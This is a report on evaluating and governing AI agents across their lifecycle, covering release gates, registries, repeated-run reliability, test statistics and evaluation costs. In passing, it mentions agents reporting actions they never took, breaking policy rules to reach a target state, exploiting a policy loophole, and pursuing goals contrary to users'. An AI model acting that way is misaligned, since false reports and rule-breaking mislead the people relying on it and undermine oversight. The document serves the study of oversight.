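# Can evaluation-centred governance scale to full-lifecycle oversight of AI agents?

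## What evaluation-centred governance is, and what scaling it would mean

Evaluation-centred governance is a way of overseeing AI agents that uses test results to decide whether a company may release an agent, how closely the company watches it in use, and when the company must change or withdraw it. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a code runner or a company database. An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable procedure that scores what an AI system does against stated criteria. Software makers have long tested products before shipping them. Evaluation-centred governance extends testing across the agent's whole life, from the training of its model until the company switches it off, and automates most of the scoring.

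Governance is broader than evaluation. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) distinguishes both from compliance. Evaluation measures how an agent behaves under test. Compliance concerns whether the agent and its use satisfy the law and company policy. Governance concerns whether the organisation has an owner for the agent, a procedure for approving it, records to audit and a way to roll it back. An agent can score well in evaluation even if nobody has the authority to turn it off. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which sells software for this kind of review, but the distinction does not depend on the product.

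### A payroll agent and the parts around it

A company might use an agent to answer employees' questions about pay and change records. Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, built similar agents, with tools for looking up employees, calculating payroll, managing leave and checking compliance. An employee might write that last month's pay was too low because the system shows a day of paid leave as unpaid. The agent would find the employee, read the leave record, recalculate the pay, correct the record and reply.

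That run, from the request to the last action, is a session. Its stored record is a trace, which consists of the messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning the system logs. The scaffold is the software around the model that makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and scaffold together. Rewriting the payroll agent's instructions changes the scaffold, so last month's scores are for a different agent.

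The company can score the agent in two settings. Offline evaluation uses prepared tasks outside live use, with invented employees and known right answers. Online evaluation scores what the agent does with real employees, during or after the session. In either setting, the grader can be a person, ordinary code or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores the output or trace of another AI system. Code is fast and cheap, and works well for checking whether the corrected figure is in the database, but it tends to reject valid answers that its author did not foresee. An LLM judge can assess whether the agent explained the correction properly, but its scores vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises checking them against human experts.

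Scores then feed two kinds of control, release gates and guardrails. A release gate lets a version of an agent move to its next stage only if its scores meet set thresholds, such as leaving the right figure in the database in 98% of test cases. A guardrail is a check within a session that can stop or change a single action before it takes effect, such as an attempt to edit the wrong employee's bank details.

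Eval engineering is the industry's term for designing, running and maintaining evaluations as working software. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for company AI systems, treats test cases as versioned files kept alongside the agent. It warns that teams who improvise test cases before each release can't tell when something that used to work has stopped working.

### Why testing single answers is not enough

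A tester can evaluate a question-answering model by asking it a question and marking the answer, but an agent's answer may not match what it did. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The payroll agent might likewise report a correction that it never made, or made to the wrong month.

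An early error can also make the final result wrong even if every later step is flawless. For example, the agent might start by picking the wrong one of two employees with the same surname. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. The survey lists measures for the intermediate steps: whether the agent needed a tool at all, whether it chose the right one, and whether it filled in the right values.

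Then there is variation between runs. The same request, put twice to the same agent, can lead to different steps and a different result. Two measures capture this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task, three attempts give

- pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%
- pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

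Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, whereas pass^k is closer to what employees need when each expects the correct pay. The arithmetic assumes the same success rate on every task, but an agent that averages 75% might instead always complete three quarters of the tasks and always fail the rest. Its pass^3 would be 75%, and the company could have a person handle the tasks it fails. The company would need to run each task more than once to distinguish this agent from one that succeeds 75% of the time on every task.

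Real systems fall in between. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) asked an agent in live use 739 questions, ten times each, which it answered from product documentation. It found the right page in 61.5% of all runs. It found the page every time for 50.9% of the questions, only in some runs for 18.5%, and never for 30.6%. Much of the divergence began early, and the number of searches the agent launched at the first step accounted for a fifth of the pairs of runs that ended in different answers. In 185 pairs, the two runs contradicted each other on the facts even though they had followed the same search steps. This is one system, and finding the right page is only a proxy for answering correctly, but a similar agent could give an employee different answers about holiday pay on Monday and Thursday.

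The same variation makes scores hard to compare. Developers often rank coding agents on *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of real programming problems. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of this benchmark for each of six agent set-ups, and single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. If a gate admits a new version because it beat the old one by two points in one run, the decision depends partly on luck.

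Better models have not removed the problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each task five times. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 75% of the time scores only 0.25. Consistency stayed low across all the models, and overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose a good deal. The newer models did break fewer rules and judge their own confidence better. The study used only one scaffold for each of its two benchmarks, so another scaffold might do better.

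### The stages of an agent's life

Evaluation has a different decision to inform at each stage.

| Stage | What happens to the payroll agent | What evaluation should help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer trains the model; the company picks one and may adapt it | Whether the model is fit to build on |
| Testing | The agent handles invented employees in a closed copy of the system | Whether it may touch real records |
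| Internal use | The payroll department tries it on real requests and checks its work | Whether the test scores hold up outside the test |
| Release | The company opens it to some staff, then to all | Whether to widen access, wait or roll back |
| Live use | Employees start thousands of sessions | Which actions to stop, which sessions to review, whether behaviour has shifted |
| Change | The company swaps the model, edits the instructions or adds a tool | Whether the new version still does what the old one did |
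| Retirement | The company withdraws the agent or replaces it | Whether the evidence still justifies keeping it |

Several proposals set out procedures for parts of this sequence. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes three tiers of gate: prepared tests, then a simulation with hostile and unusual cases, then a limited live release that can be quickly reversed. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), a model needs both adequate scores and a person's approval to enter production, and is suspended automatically if its scores later fall. Kang and Wang tie each step, including retirement, to an agent registry, a catalogue that records every agent's status and scores.

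Change deserves more attention, because an agent rarely stays the same for long. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an agent inside a clinical records system whose team runs the full set of tests on every modification before deploying it. The paper acknowledges that fixed test cases cannot capture live use. Even if nobody modifies an agent, its scores can become out of date through drift, a change over time in the agent's behaviour, its users or its surroundings. For example, a new tax year is enough to make the payroll agent's earlier scores out of date.

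Live use is also harder to score. The designers of an offline test know what the employee's pay should be, but in a real session nobody has worked it out beforehand, so the monitor must either redo the work or look for signs of trouble. Research has concentrated on the easier problem of offline testing. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that testing contributed the largest share of the research, while evidence from sustained operation was more limited.

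### Evaluation as a continuous function: EDDOps

The fullest statement of the lifecycle idea is Evaluation-Driven Development and Operations, or EDDOps. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development and Operations of LLM Agents*, call for evaluation to be "a continuous, governing function rather than a terminal checkpoint". They reviewed 134 academic papers and 27 industry sources, and the gaps they found correspond to six drivers, which Kang and Wang label D1 to D6:

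1. Lifecycle coverage. Evaluation should continue after release. In 93% of the academic papers it took place only before deployment, against 44% of the industry sources.
2. A mix of metrics. Overall success rates need company from measures of the steps in between. Two thirds of the academic papers relied mainly on overall scores.
3. System-level anchoring. The object of the test should be the whole agent, tools included. Two thirds of the academic papers looked mainly at the model.
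4. Adaptive evaluation. Test cases should change as conditions change. Three of the 134 papers went beyond fixed ones.
5. Closed feedback loops. Results should lead to changes in the agent. 29% of the academic papers reported this, and 81% of the industry sources.
6. Meaningful human oversight. People should take part in the scoring where the stakes are high. 88% of the academic papers used automated scoring alone.

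Some of the imbalance is expected because academics often test agents that nobody has deployed. The sample of 27 industry sources is also small, and the figures cover literature from 2024 and early 2025. Still, they show that little evidence had been published on the later half of an agent's lifecycle.

EDDOps is a loop of four steps: plan the evaluation, write the test cases, run them offline and online, then use the results to adjust the agent. Priorities depend on risk, so the payroll agent would get far more test cases for wrong changes of bank account than for clumsy sentences about holiday entitlement. The loop is a design, and there is little evidence that it works at scale. Kang and Wang's trial used six agents, invented tool data, fifteen single-question cases and nine longer conversations, which is enough to show that the parts work together.

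### The bottleneck argument

Jason Bloomberg, an industry analyst, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Eval engineering* (2026) that governing agents depends on validators, which are separate AI agents that check another agent's work. In the strongest version, several independent validators examine each agent, which may proceed only when enough of them agree. Bloomberg says that this mostly hasn't been built yet. From interviews with vendors, he concludes that they are all held back by validators being too slow and too expensive for live automated work. Testing before release largely avoids this problem because no employee is waiting for the result and the number of cases is fixed.

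The vendors Bloomberg describes get round the bottleneck in different ways. Maxim AI scores a sample of live sessions, concentrating on risky ones, outside the agents' workflow. Arize AI runs light monitoring throughout and saves LLM judges for high-risk situations. Conscium moves the checking into simulations. Galileo AI uses a small evaluator model that, according to the article, is cheap enough to score every session, and Bloomberg rates this approach the most advanced.

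These interviews are decent evidence of what is on sale and how it works. They are also some evidence that the bottleneck exists, since firms with rival products describe the same problem and have designed their products to work around it. But each firm gains if buyers believe that the problem is serious and that its own product solves it. The article gives no price per session, delay or error rate for any validator, so readers cannot tell from it how large the bottleneck is or whether Galileo's cheaper checks catch as much as the expensive ones. Bloomberg discloses that his firm, Intellyx, advises technology vendors and that Splunk is a former customer. Cisco was about to buy Galileo and fold it into Splunk.

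The interviews also do not establish that validators are indispensable. A company can prevent a whole class of failures without validators by letting the payroll agent read records but not change them. This restriction makes the agent less useful, and validators are an attempt to preserve that usefulness.

### Four tests of scale

Whether evaluation can scale to an agent's whole lifecycle depends on coverage, cost, delay and validity. These trade off against one another, so a product can do well on one without making evaluation any easier to scale.

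Coverage is the extent to which evaluation reaches every stage and every session. Suppose the payroll agent runs 10,000 sessions a month and corrupts a record in ten of them. A judge that scores a random 5% of sessions has about a 60% chance of missing all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Selecting risky sessions improves the odds if the risk can be recognised in advance. Coverage also depends on when the evaluation was done. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) asks, among other questions, whether any given governance evidence still applies today, and a score from before the last model upgrade may not.

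Cost depends on how often something must be scored and how many judges must score it. At 10,000 sessions a month, the 5% sample requires 500 calls to a judge, while scoring every finished session once requires 10,000. If three validators must approve each of eight steps, the total rises to 240,000 calls. Paying people to investigate the alarms is an additional cost.

How long a check can wait depends on the action. A mistaken leave entry does no harm until payday, so checking it that evening is soon enough. But if the agent shows one employee another's salary, only a check beforehand can prevent the harm, and the employee has to wait for that check.

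An evaluation is valid if a good score means safe behaviour. Two basic measures of a judge or monitor are recall, the share of truly bad cases that it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of acceptable cases that it wrongly flags. The tests can be wrong too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, and scored 95% after Anthropic repaired faulty grading and used a less restrictive scaffold. The same model was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Anthropic presents this as a case of a model outgrowing its test, but a payroll department that needs its rules followed might well consider it a failure.

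A sound measurement can still leave out something important. Rabanser and colleagues propose requiring minimum reliability scores before an agent moves from a pilot into production. They warn that such scores are not sufficient, because an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with the user's.

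## How test scores decide whether an agent is released or withdrawn

A test score governs an agent only if something acts on it. Kang and Wang propose that the agent registry should do this. They argue that most registries only record decisions people have already made, so agents can go live without test evidence, stay live for months after their last test, and keep running after a newer version has replaced them. In their design, the registry controls each agent's status and changes it only when evidence supports the change.

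### The registry's five states

| State | What the agent may do | What puts it there |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Run in development only | Registration, or an emergency rollback |
| Approved | Enter a trial or limited release | It passes all six gates |
| Published | Serve live users | It keeps passing over repeated rounds of tests, and a person signs off |
| Deprecated | Keep running, with a warning to its users | A score falls below its threshold, a newer version passes, or the scores are too old |
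| Retired | Nothing, though its test history remains for audit | The grace period is over, its users have moved and its traffic has stopped |

To leave draft, an agent must meet six thresholds at once:

- faithfulness to its source material of at least 0.80
- correctness of at least 0.90
- accuracy in using tools of at least 0.90
- helpfulness of at least 0.70
- a response time of at most 15 seconds
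- harmful output in at most 5% of cases

Because the gates are separate, an agent cannot make up for wrong answers by being helpful. LLM judges produce some of the scores, so their errors affect the gate results. The harm threshold is loose for live use, because a payroll agent with 10,000 sessions a month could have 500 harmful ones and still meet it.

Scores also expire, after seven days in the trial. The registry then flags the agent and reruns its tests. Passing restarts the time limit, and failing demotes the agent automatically. Promotion to live use, however, needs a person's approval. This difference makes sense where suspending a good agent does less harm than leaving a bad one running.

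A demoted agent keeps running through a 30-day grace period, and the registry retires it only once its traffic has stopped, so a department that never switches could keep it running indefinitely. Kang and Wang define deprecated agents as still discoverable by other agents, yet report that searches left them out. Employees could still open the agent directly in either case. An emergency rollback to draft is faster, but the design reserves it for critical failures such as a data breach, so a payroll agent whose correctness slipped from 0.95 to 0.85 could keep changing records throughout the grace period.

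### The trial with six agents

Kang and Wang built six agents by deploying each of three models, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Pro, in two ways. Each agent answered five prompts for the initial gate check. The four Claude agents reached "published" status. The two Nova Pro agents stayed at "approved" because Nova Pro scored 0.733 for helpfulness on single questions but only 0.22 in longer conversations.

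Nova Pro cleared the 0.70 threshold on single questions, and Kang and Wang still rate it eligible for that kind of work. But an employee disputing a payslip is likely to need several exchanges, so a payroll department that tested only single questions would have released the weaker agent.

One Nova Pro agent scored 0.800 for correctness, and the results mark it as passing although the stated gate is 0.90. The only comment on this is a note that Nova Pro passed with the lowest margins. A later table lists Nova Pro's correctness as 1.000, with no explanation of the difference. If the software had applied the threshold to the first score, the agent would have stayed in draft. An unexplained pass is a serious flaw in a system built on the rule that no agent advances without evidence.

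The trial tested withdrawal even less. No published agent deteriorated, so Kang and Wang worked through a hypothetical demotion and checked the age limit by backdating timestamps. The mechanism can evidently change an agent's status, but the trial did not test whether the scores would show that a live agent had gone wrong.

### How little a short test proves

Suppose a gate requires 90% correctness and the test has five questions, each marked right or wrong. Four right answers make 80%, so only a perfect score passes. An agent that is right 80% of the time will pass about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If its developers resubmit it unchanged after each failure, its chance of passing within three attempts is about 70%.

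A strict 90% gate can also demote good agents. Kang and Wang's cost estimate assumes five prompts, four times a month. An agent that is right 95% of the time would fail a five-prompt test 23% of the time, because one wrong answer lowers its score to 80%. On that schedule, it would have a 64% chance of failing at least once in a given month, and each failure would demote it.

Even a perfect score leaves a lot of room for failure. Let p be the agent's true failure rate and n the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

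- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
- p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation is poor for five trials, where the exact bound is 45%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, gives bounds of 13.9% for 20 clean trials and 5.8% for 50. So after 50 clean trials, the payroll department still could not rule out 580 bad sessions a month. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean trials.

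The required number of test episodes also depends on how much confidence the company wants. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on policies trained by reinforcement learning, finds that 45 episodes without a failure are enough to claim with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Making the same claim with 95% confidence takes 59 episodes, or 93 if one of them fails.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble live use. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share equipment or operators. Similarly, asking an agent the same five payroll questions ten times provides little evidence about how it would answer other questions. Rabanser and colleagues see a deeper problem: there is no fixed population of tasks to sample, because an agent may encounter web pages, tools and requests that nobody listed at design time. The bound then holds only for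 the kind of task tested.

One remedy is to draw the trials from real requests. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends a shadow-mode stage, in which the agent handles live requests but can only read, so its mistakes have no effect. At 10,000 sessions a month, the payroll agent would complete 3,000 in about nine days, though someone would still have to establish the right answer in each.

Testing alone will not reach the standards of older safety-critical industries. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without such an error. Aviation also relies on design rules. One requires flight-critical software to behave deterministically, and AI agents do not.

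### Gates that allow for uncertainty

A gate can use the lower end of a confidence range instead of the raw score. *READY or Not* (2026) does this, choosing its thresholds on one set of cases and freezing them before testing on 375 others. To pass a 90% correctness gate under a 95% lower bound, an agent would have to answer at least 29 questions, all correctly, and more if it got any wrong. The paper's bound covers only the cases the agent handles itself. The method assumes a success rate for cases that go to human reviewers, so an optimistic assumption can make the whole system look better than it is.

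A release gate can treat too little evidence differently from evidence of failure. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes that a gate deploy the agent, block it, or refer it to a person if the result is inconclusive or the tests cover too little. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a similar rule for a chat agent in production, in which three layers of tests each return promote, hold or roll back, and a pass rate below 60% in any layer blocks the release. So far only one layer runs as an automatic gate, while the other two inform people's decisions.

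A test of five tasks can still catch an agent that is plainly broken, though it can't rule out occasional failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to start with five to ten tasks from real work, run the current production system on them as a baseline, and write down the rule for promoting a candidate before testing it. The aim at that stage is a trustworthy release process, and the team adds tasks as failures turn up in live use.

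### Success on every run

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, a measure that counts only success on all k runs of a task. To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for each task is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, C(c, k)/C(n, k), and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. For example, if six of eight runs succeed, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is about 36%.

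In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent must resolve the request with database tools while following a written policy. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state and the agent gave the customer the necessary information. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of the same task, was below 25%. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) rounds this to a fall from 60% to 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2% (0.61⁸), so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks dependably.

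Models newer than GPT-4o do better on this kind of task. *GRADUS* (2026) reports results on τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor. The gap is still wide on harder work. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 45 auditing tasks that involved completing spreadsheets from a client's records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on business workflows, with twenty runs per task.

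| Source | Model | One run | Every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61% | under 25% (8 runs) |
| *GRADUS* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% (3 runs) |
| *GRADUS* | GPT-5.2 | 86% | 76% (3 runs) |
| Huang and colleagues | Best of eleven | 69% | 44% (8 runs) |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 48% (20 runs) |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 47% (20 runs) |

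The rows use different numbers of runs, so they do not rank the models against one another. Within the business workflows, however, how the models compare depends heavily on the measure. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single runs and second on consistency. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once in twenty runs but had a pass^20 of only 18%. A release gate based on the best of several attempts would admit it, and employees would get an agent less reliable than its score suggested.

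Both versions of the measure are reliable only if the tasks are free of errors. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. According to Hugging Face, an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the original airline tasks. The fall from 61% comes from the shop tasks, which also had errors, but *SEATauBench* (2026) uses a later release that corrects them. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can reach the right database state by breaking a rule, for instance by processing a return without the customer's confirmation. A payroll test that checked only the final figure would also miss a broken rule.

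*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore applies pass^k to the safety rules. The agent attempts each scenario three to five times and must obey the rules every time; a good average elsewhere can't offset a breach. This is stricter than a single run, but an agent that breaks a rule one time in ten would still pass five trials 59% of the time. More runs would catch more of these agents but make testing more expensive.

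### What else a gate should measure

Rabanser and colleagues define twelve measures of reliability, in four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs give the same result, follow similar steps and use similar resources
- Robustness: whether the agent copes with reworded requests, failing tools and changed data formats
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how serious the breaches are

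The overall score averages the first three groups. It excludes safety because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. The safety scores rely on an LLM judge, which adds its own errors.

The results suggest that a release gate for a payroll agent should test reworded requests and check sums of money. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some lost accuracy when the researchers reworded the request, especially on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research tasks. On τ-bench, the most common breach was a wrong sum of money, such as an incorrect charge or refund.

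Newer models are better at judging their own confidence, but this is of limited use because a model can estimate its overall success rate well without knowing which tasks it will fail. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help a payroll clerk choose what to check. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even a modest ability to improve their accuracy by skipping tasks on which they had low confidence. A company should be wary of a gate that relies on an agent to hand over its hard cases.

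Reliability needs to be measured separately from capability. Rabanser and colleagues accept that separate measures would be redundant for an agent that never fails, but no current agent is close to that on realistic work. Smaller models in their study were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability thresholds should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be a good assistant to a clerk who approves every change to pay records, but unacceptable if it makes those changes alone.

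### When to test again

A seven-day limit on scores catches gradual drift but not a change made the day after a test, so changes also need to trigger retesting. According to Ge and colleagues, a released version can include, besides its model, the prompts, the packaged software it runs in, its tools, its permissions, and the rules on when it needs approval. A change to any of these makes a new version that needs its own test.

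In Kang and Wang's system, a new model enters the registry as a separate draft, linked to the version it may replace. It replaces that version only if it passes the gates with a higher quality score. They suggest a faster route for low-risk updates, such as changes to the prompt alone, but have not worked out its rules. Rabanser and colleagues warn that even minor changes to a prompt can alter an agent's behaviour, so a faster route should still include the safety tests.

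An agent that hasn't changed can also make mistakes when one of its tools does, for example if the payroll database starts returning dates in another format. Wider permissions are easier to overlook because they don't change the agent's software. But if the agent could only read records during its tests, its scores are no evidence of what it would write once it had permission.

The company should then compare the new version with the old one case by case. *AgentDevel* (2026) counts the cases that flip from pass to fail separately from those that flip from fail to pass. Suppose the payroll agent's score rises from 90 to 92 out of 100 because it now solves six more holiday questions but fails four bank-detail changes that it used to get right. The company should probably reject the update despite the higher score. Running each case once per version is too noisy for this comparison, because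 an unchanged agent that passes a case 75% of the time will pass the first run and fail the second in about 19% of pairs.

Failures in live use should also become test cases. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, experts remove sensitive data from each incident and turn it into a reproducible case, which becomes permanent once the fix is in place. The team may retire an obsolete case after a review, but may not drop a failing one to get a release through.

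### Showing that the tested version is the one in use

A company can test one version carefully and serve another by accident. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* describes how this happens on its Foundry platform, where requests go by default to the latest version of an agent. A team that uploads a candidate for testing may thereby release it. The safe order is:

1. Fix live traffic to the current version.
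2. Create the candidate and record its exact version number.
3. Test that version.
4. Have a person approve it, and direct traffic to that number, never to whatever is now "latest".
5. Check which version and settings are actually live.

Foundry's versions are immutable, so nobody can edit the candidate between the test and the release. People, deployment software and security tools may still be able to change settings outside the version. Microsoft therefore treats each region as a separate release and advises checking the version, model, tools, settings and access in each.

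The company needs to use the same identifiers in its test results and live traces so that it can later prove which tests a released version passed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends labelling records with the versions of the tools and environment, along with the judge's settings and prompt. An auditor could then trace a disputed payroll session to the tests that its version passed. If an outside provider hosts the model, the company can vouch only for its own part of the system. It should ask for a model version that the provider commits not to change, and regularly rerun a few known cases in case the provider changes it anyway.

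## What it costs to test agents, and how far the bill can be cut

A company that retests its agent after every change pays for the test every time. The most detailed public record of this cost comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares agents on a shared set of benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes 21,730 runs, where a run is one agent's attempt at one task. They used nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and cost about $40,000 in total, or about $1.84 per run.

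### What drives the bill

Costs vary widely around that average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that a single SWE-bench Verified task on HAL cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and scaffold. The EvalEval Coalition, an AI evaluation research community, points to the scaffold as a major cause in an accounting published on Hugging Face in April 2026. The Exgentic project spent $22,000 running different agent set-ups on identical tasks and found a 33-fold spread in cost.

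Spending more on an agent often doesn't improve its results. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one HAL agent cost $1,577 and solved 40%, while another cost $171 and solved 42%. The two used different models and different scaffolds, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each. But the choice of model alone can make a large difference to cost. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices for several models in the same scaffold, and one pass through GAIA's 165 tasks cost $122 with GPT-5.5 and $1,305 with Claude 5. Kapoor and Stroebl also found that setting models to reason for longer lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. A company should therefore look for a cheaper agent before a cheaper test, since a cheaper agent also saves money in live use.

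HAL ran most combinations of agent and task only once, so its results give little evidence of how consistently agents perform. Running each combination eight times would bring the total cost to roughly $320,000. According to Hugging Face, HAL has paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

Grading can cost more than running the agent. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce twenty machine-learning papers. One agent's attempts cost about $8,000, and grading them with a small judge model costs another $1,320. A stronger judge, OpenAI's o1, would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, which is about twice the cost of the attempts. A cheaper version of PaperBench halves the cost of the attempts and cuts grading to $10 per paper, but does so by never executing the agent's code.

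### Why agent tests are hard to shrink

Researchers have found ways to test ordinary language models for much less money. HELM, a large collection of question-answering tests, cost roughly $100,000 to run across 30 models, and researchers later got nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computation. Another team cut a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. Most of the questions separated the models in much the same way, so the testers could drop them with little effect on the results.

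Ndzomga tried a similar cut on agent benchmarks by running only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed. A task that all agents pass, or all fail, doesn't help distinguish them. In the statistical model behind this rule, a task with pass rate p provides p(1 − p) of information, which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.05 at 95%. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and Hugging Face puts the saving at 2 to 3.5 times.

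Agent benchmarks can't be cut as much, partly because they are already small. HAL's version of SWE-bench Verified has only 50 tasks, so a hundredfold cut is impossible. Each remaining task still needs a full run, which takes dozens of model calls and can turn out differently by chance. Results on one task also predict results on another only weakly. In Ndzomga's data, the average correlation between tasks ranged from 0.03 on the web-browsing benchmark to 0.30 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Finally, a subset chosen using results from old scaffolds has to work for new ones.

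The subsets predicted agents' rankings more reliably than their scores. The correlation between predicted and true rankings stayed at 0.90 or above in every type of trial. But the share of the variation in scores that the best subsets could predict fell from 90% to 65% when the agents used a scaffold absent from the earlier data. That is acceptable for a leaderboard, which only ranks agents, but a release gate compares a score with a fixed threshold. For example, if a payroll agent must be 90% correct, the best of five candidates may still fall short.

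Telling apart two agents with similar scores also takes most of the tasks in a benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed benchmarks as if the tester had stopped partway. After a given share of the tasks, the tester could judge agent A better than agent B, judge it not better, or leave the comparison undecided. A share counted as enough if wrong judgements in either direction stayed within 5%, the tester rarely decided before seeing every type of task, and at most a quarter of the comparisons were left undecided.

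| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| AppWorld (using everyday apps) | 15% |
| τ-bench | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | more than 95% |

On SWE-bench Lite, the partial test made few mistakes but left too many pairs undecided. It needed fewer tasks to determine whether one agent beat another by at least five or ten points. So a small test can show that a new payroll agent is much better than the old one, but detecting a two-point improvement may take nearly the whole suite. Huang's percentages describe those benchmarks and entries, so a company would have to replay its own records to find its own figure.

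### Estimating a full score from part of a test

A company that tests one agent repeatedly has an advantage over a public leaderboard, because it has a long history of results on the same questions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) uses such a history from an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions written by analysts, and each pass takes about three hours. The study covers 574 passes over 52 days. She and Lin fitted their methods on the first 287 passes and tested them on the last 287.

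Their most accurate method relies on item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams. It models the chance that a version of the agent passes a question as

- P(pass) = σ(α · θ − β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is a list of numbers describing the version's abilities, β is the question's difficulty, and α is how strongly success on the question depends on each ability. The simplest form, the Rasch model, has one ability and an α of 1. In that model, a version with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 3.

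The history supplies α and β for every question, so a new evaluation only has to estimate θ. The software starts with a neutral guess for θ, runs the question that would reduce the uncertainty most, updates the guess and repeats. In the Rasch model, that is the question whose predicted chance of a pass is closest to 50%. The software stops after 200 questions and estimates the score as the average over all 519, using the predicted chance of a pass for each of the 319 it didn't run.

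The errors below are the average distance from the full score, in percentage points.

| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed subset, spread across difficulties | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |

An error of 1.03 points is small compared with the run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified. But using 200 of the 519 questions shrinks the test by a factor of 2.6, which is no better than Ndzomga's filter. A random sample of the same size, which needs no model, had an error only about three quarters of a point larger.

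She and Lin nevertheless deployed the fixed subsets. They built each one by sorting the questions by difficulty, dividing them into equal bands and taking the middle question from each. The questions are known in advance and can all run at once, whereas the adaptive method has to wait for each answer before choosing the next. Developers can also compare two versions of an agent question by question, since both answer the same ones. The 200-question subset worked almost as well on five other families of agents, with an error of 1.47 points, and one day of past results was enough to build a subset of similar accuracy. She and Lin advise rebuilding the subset after a material change to the agent and occasionally running the full benchmark to check the estimate.

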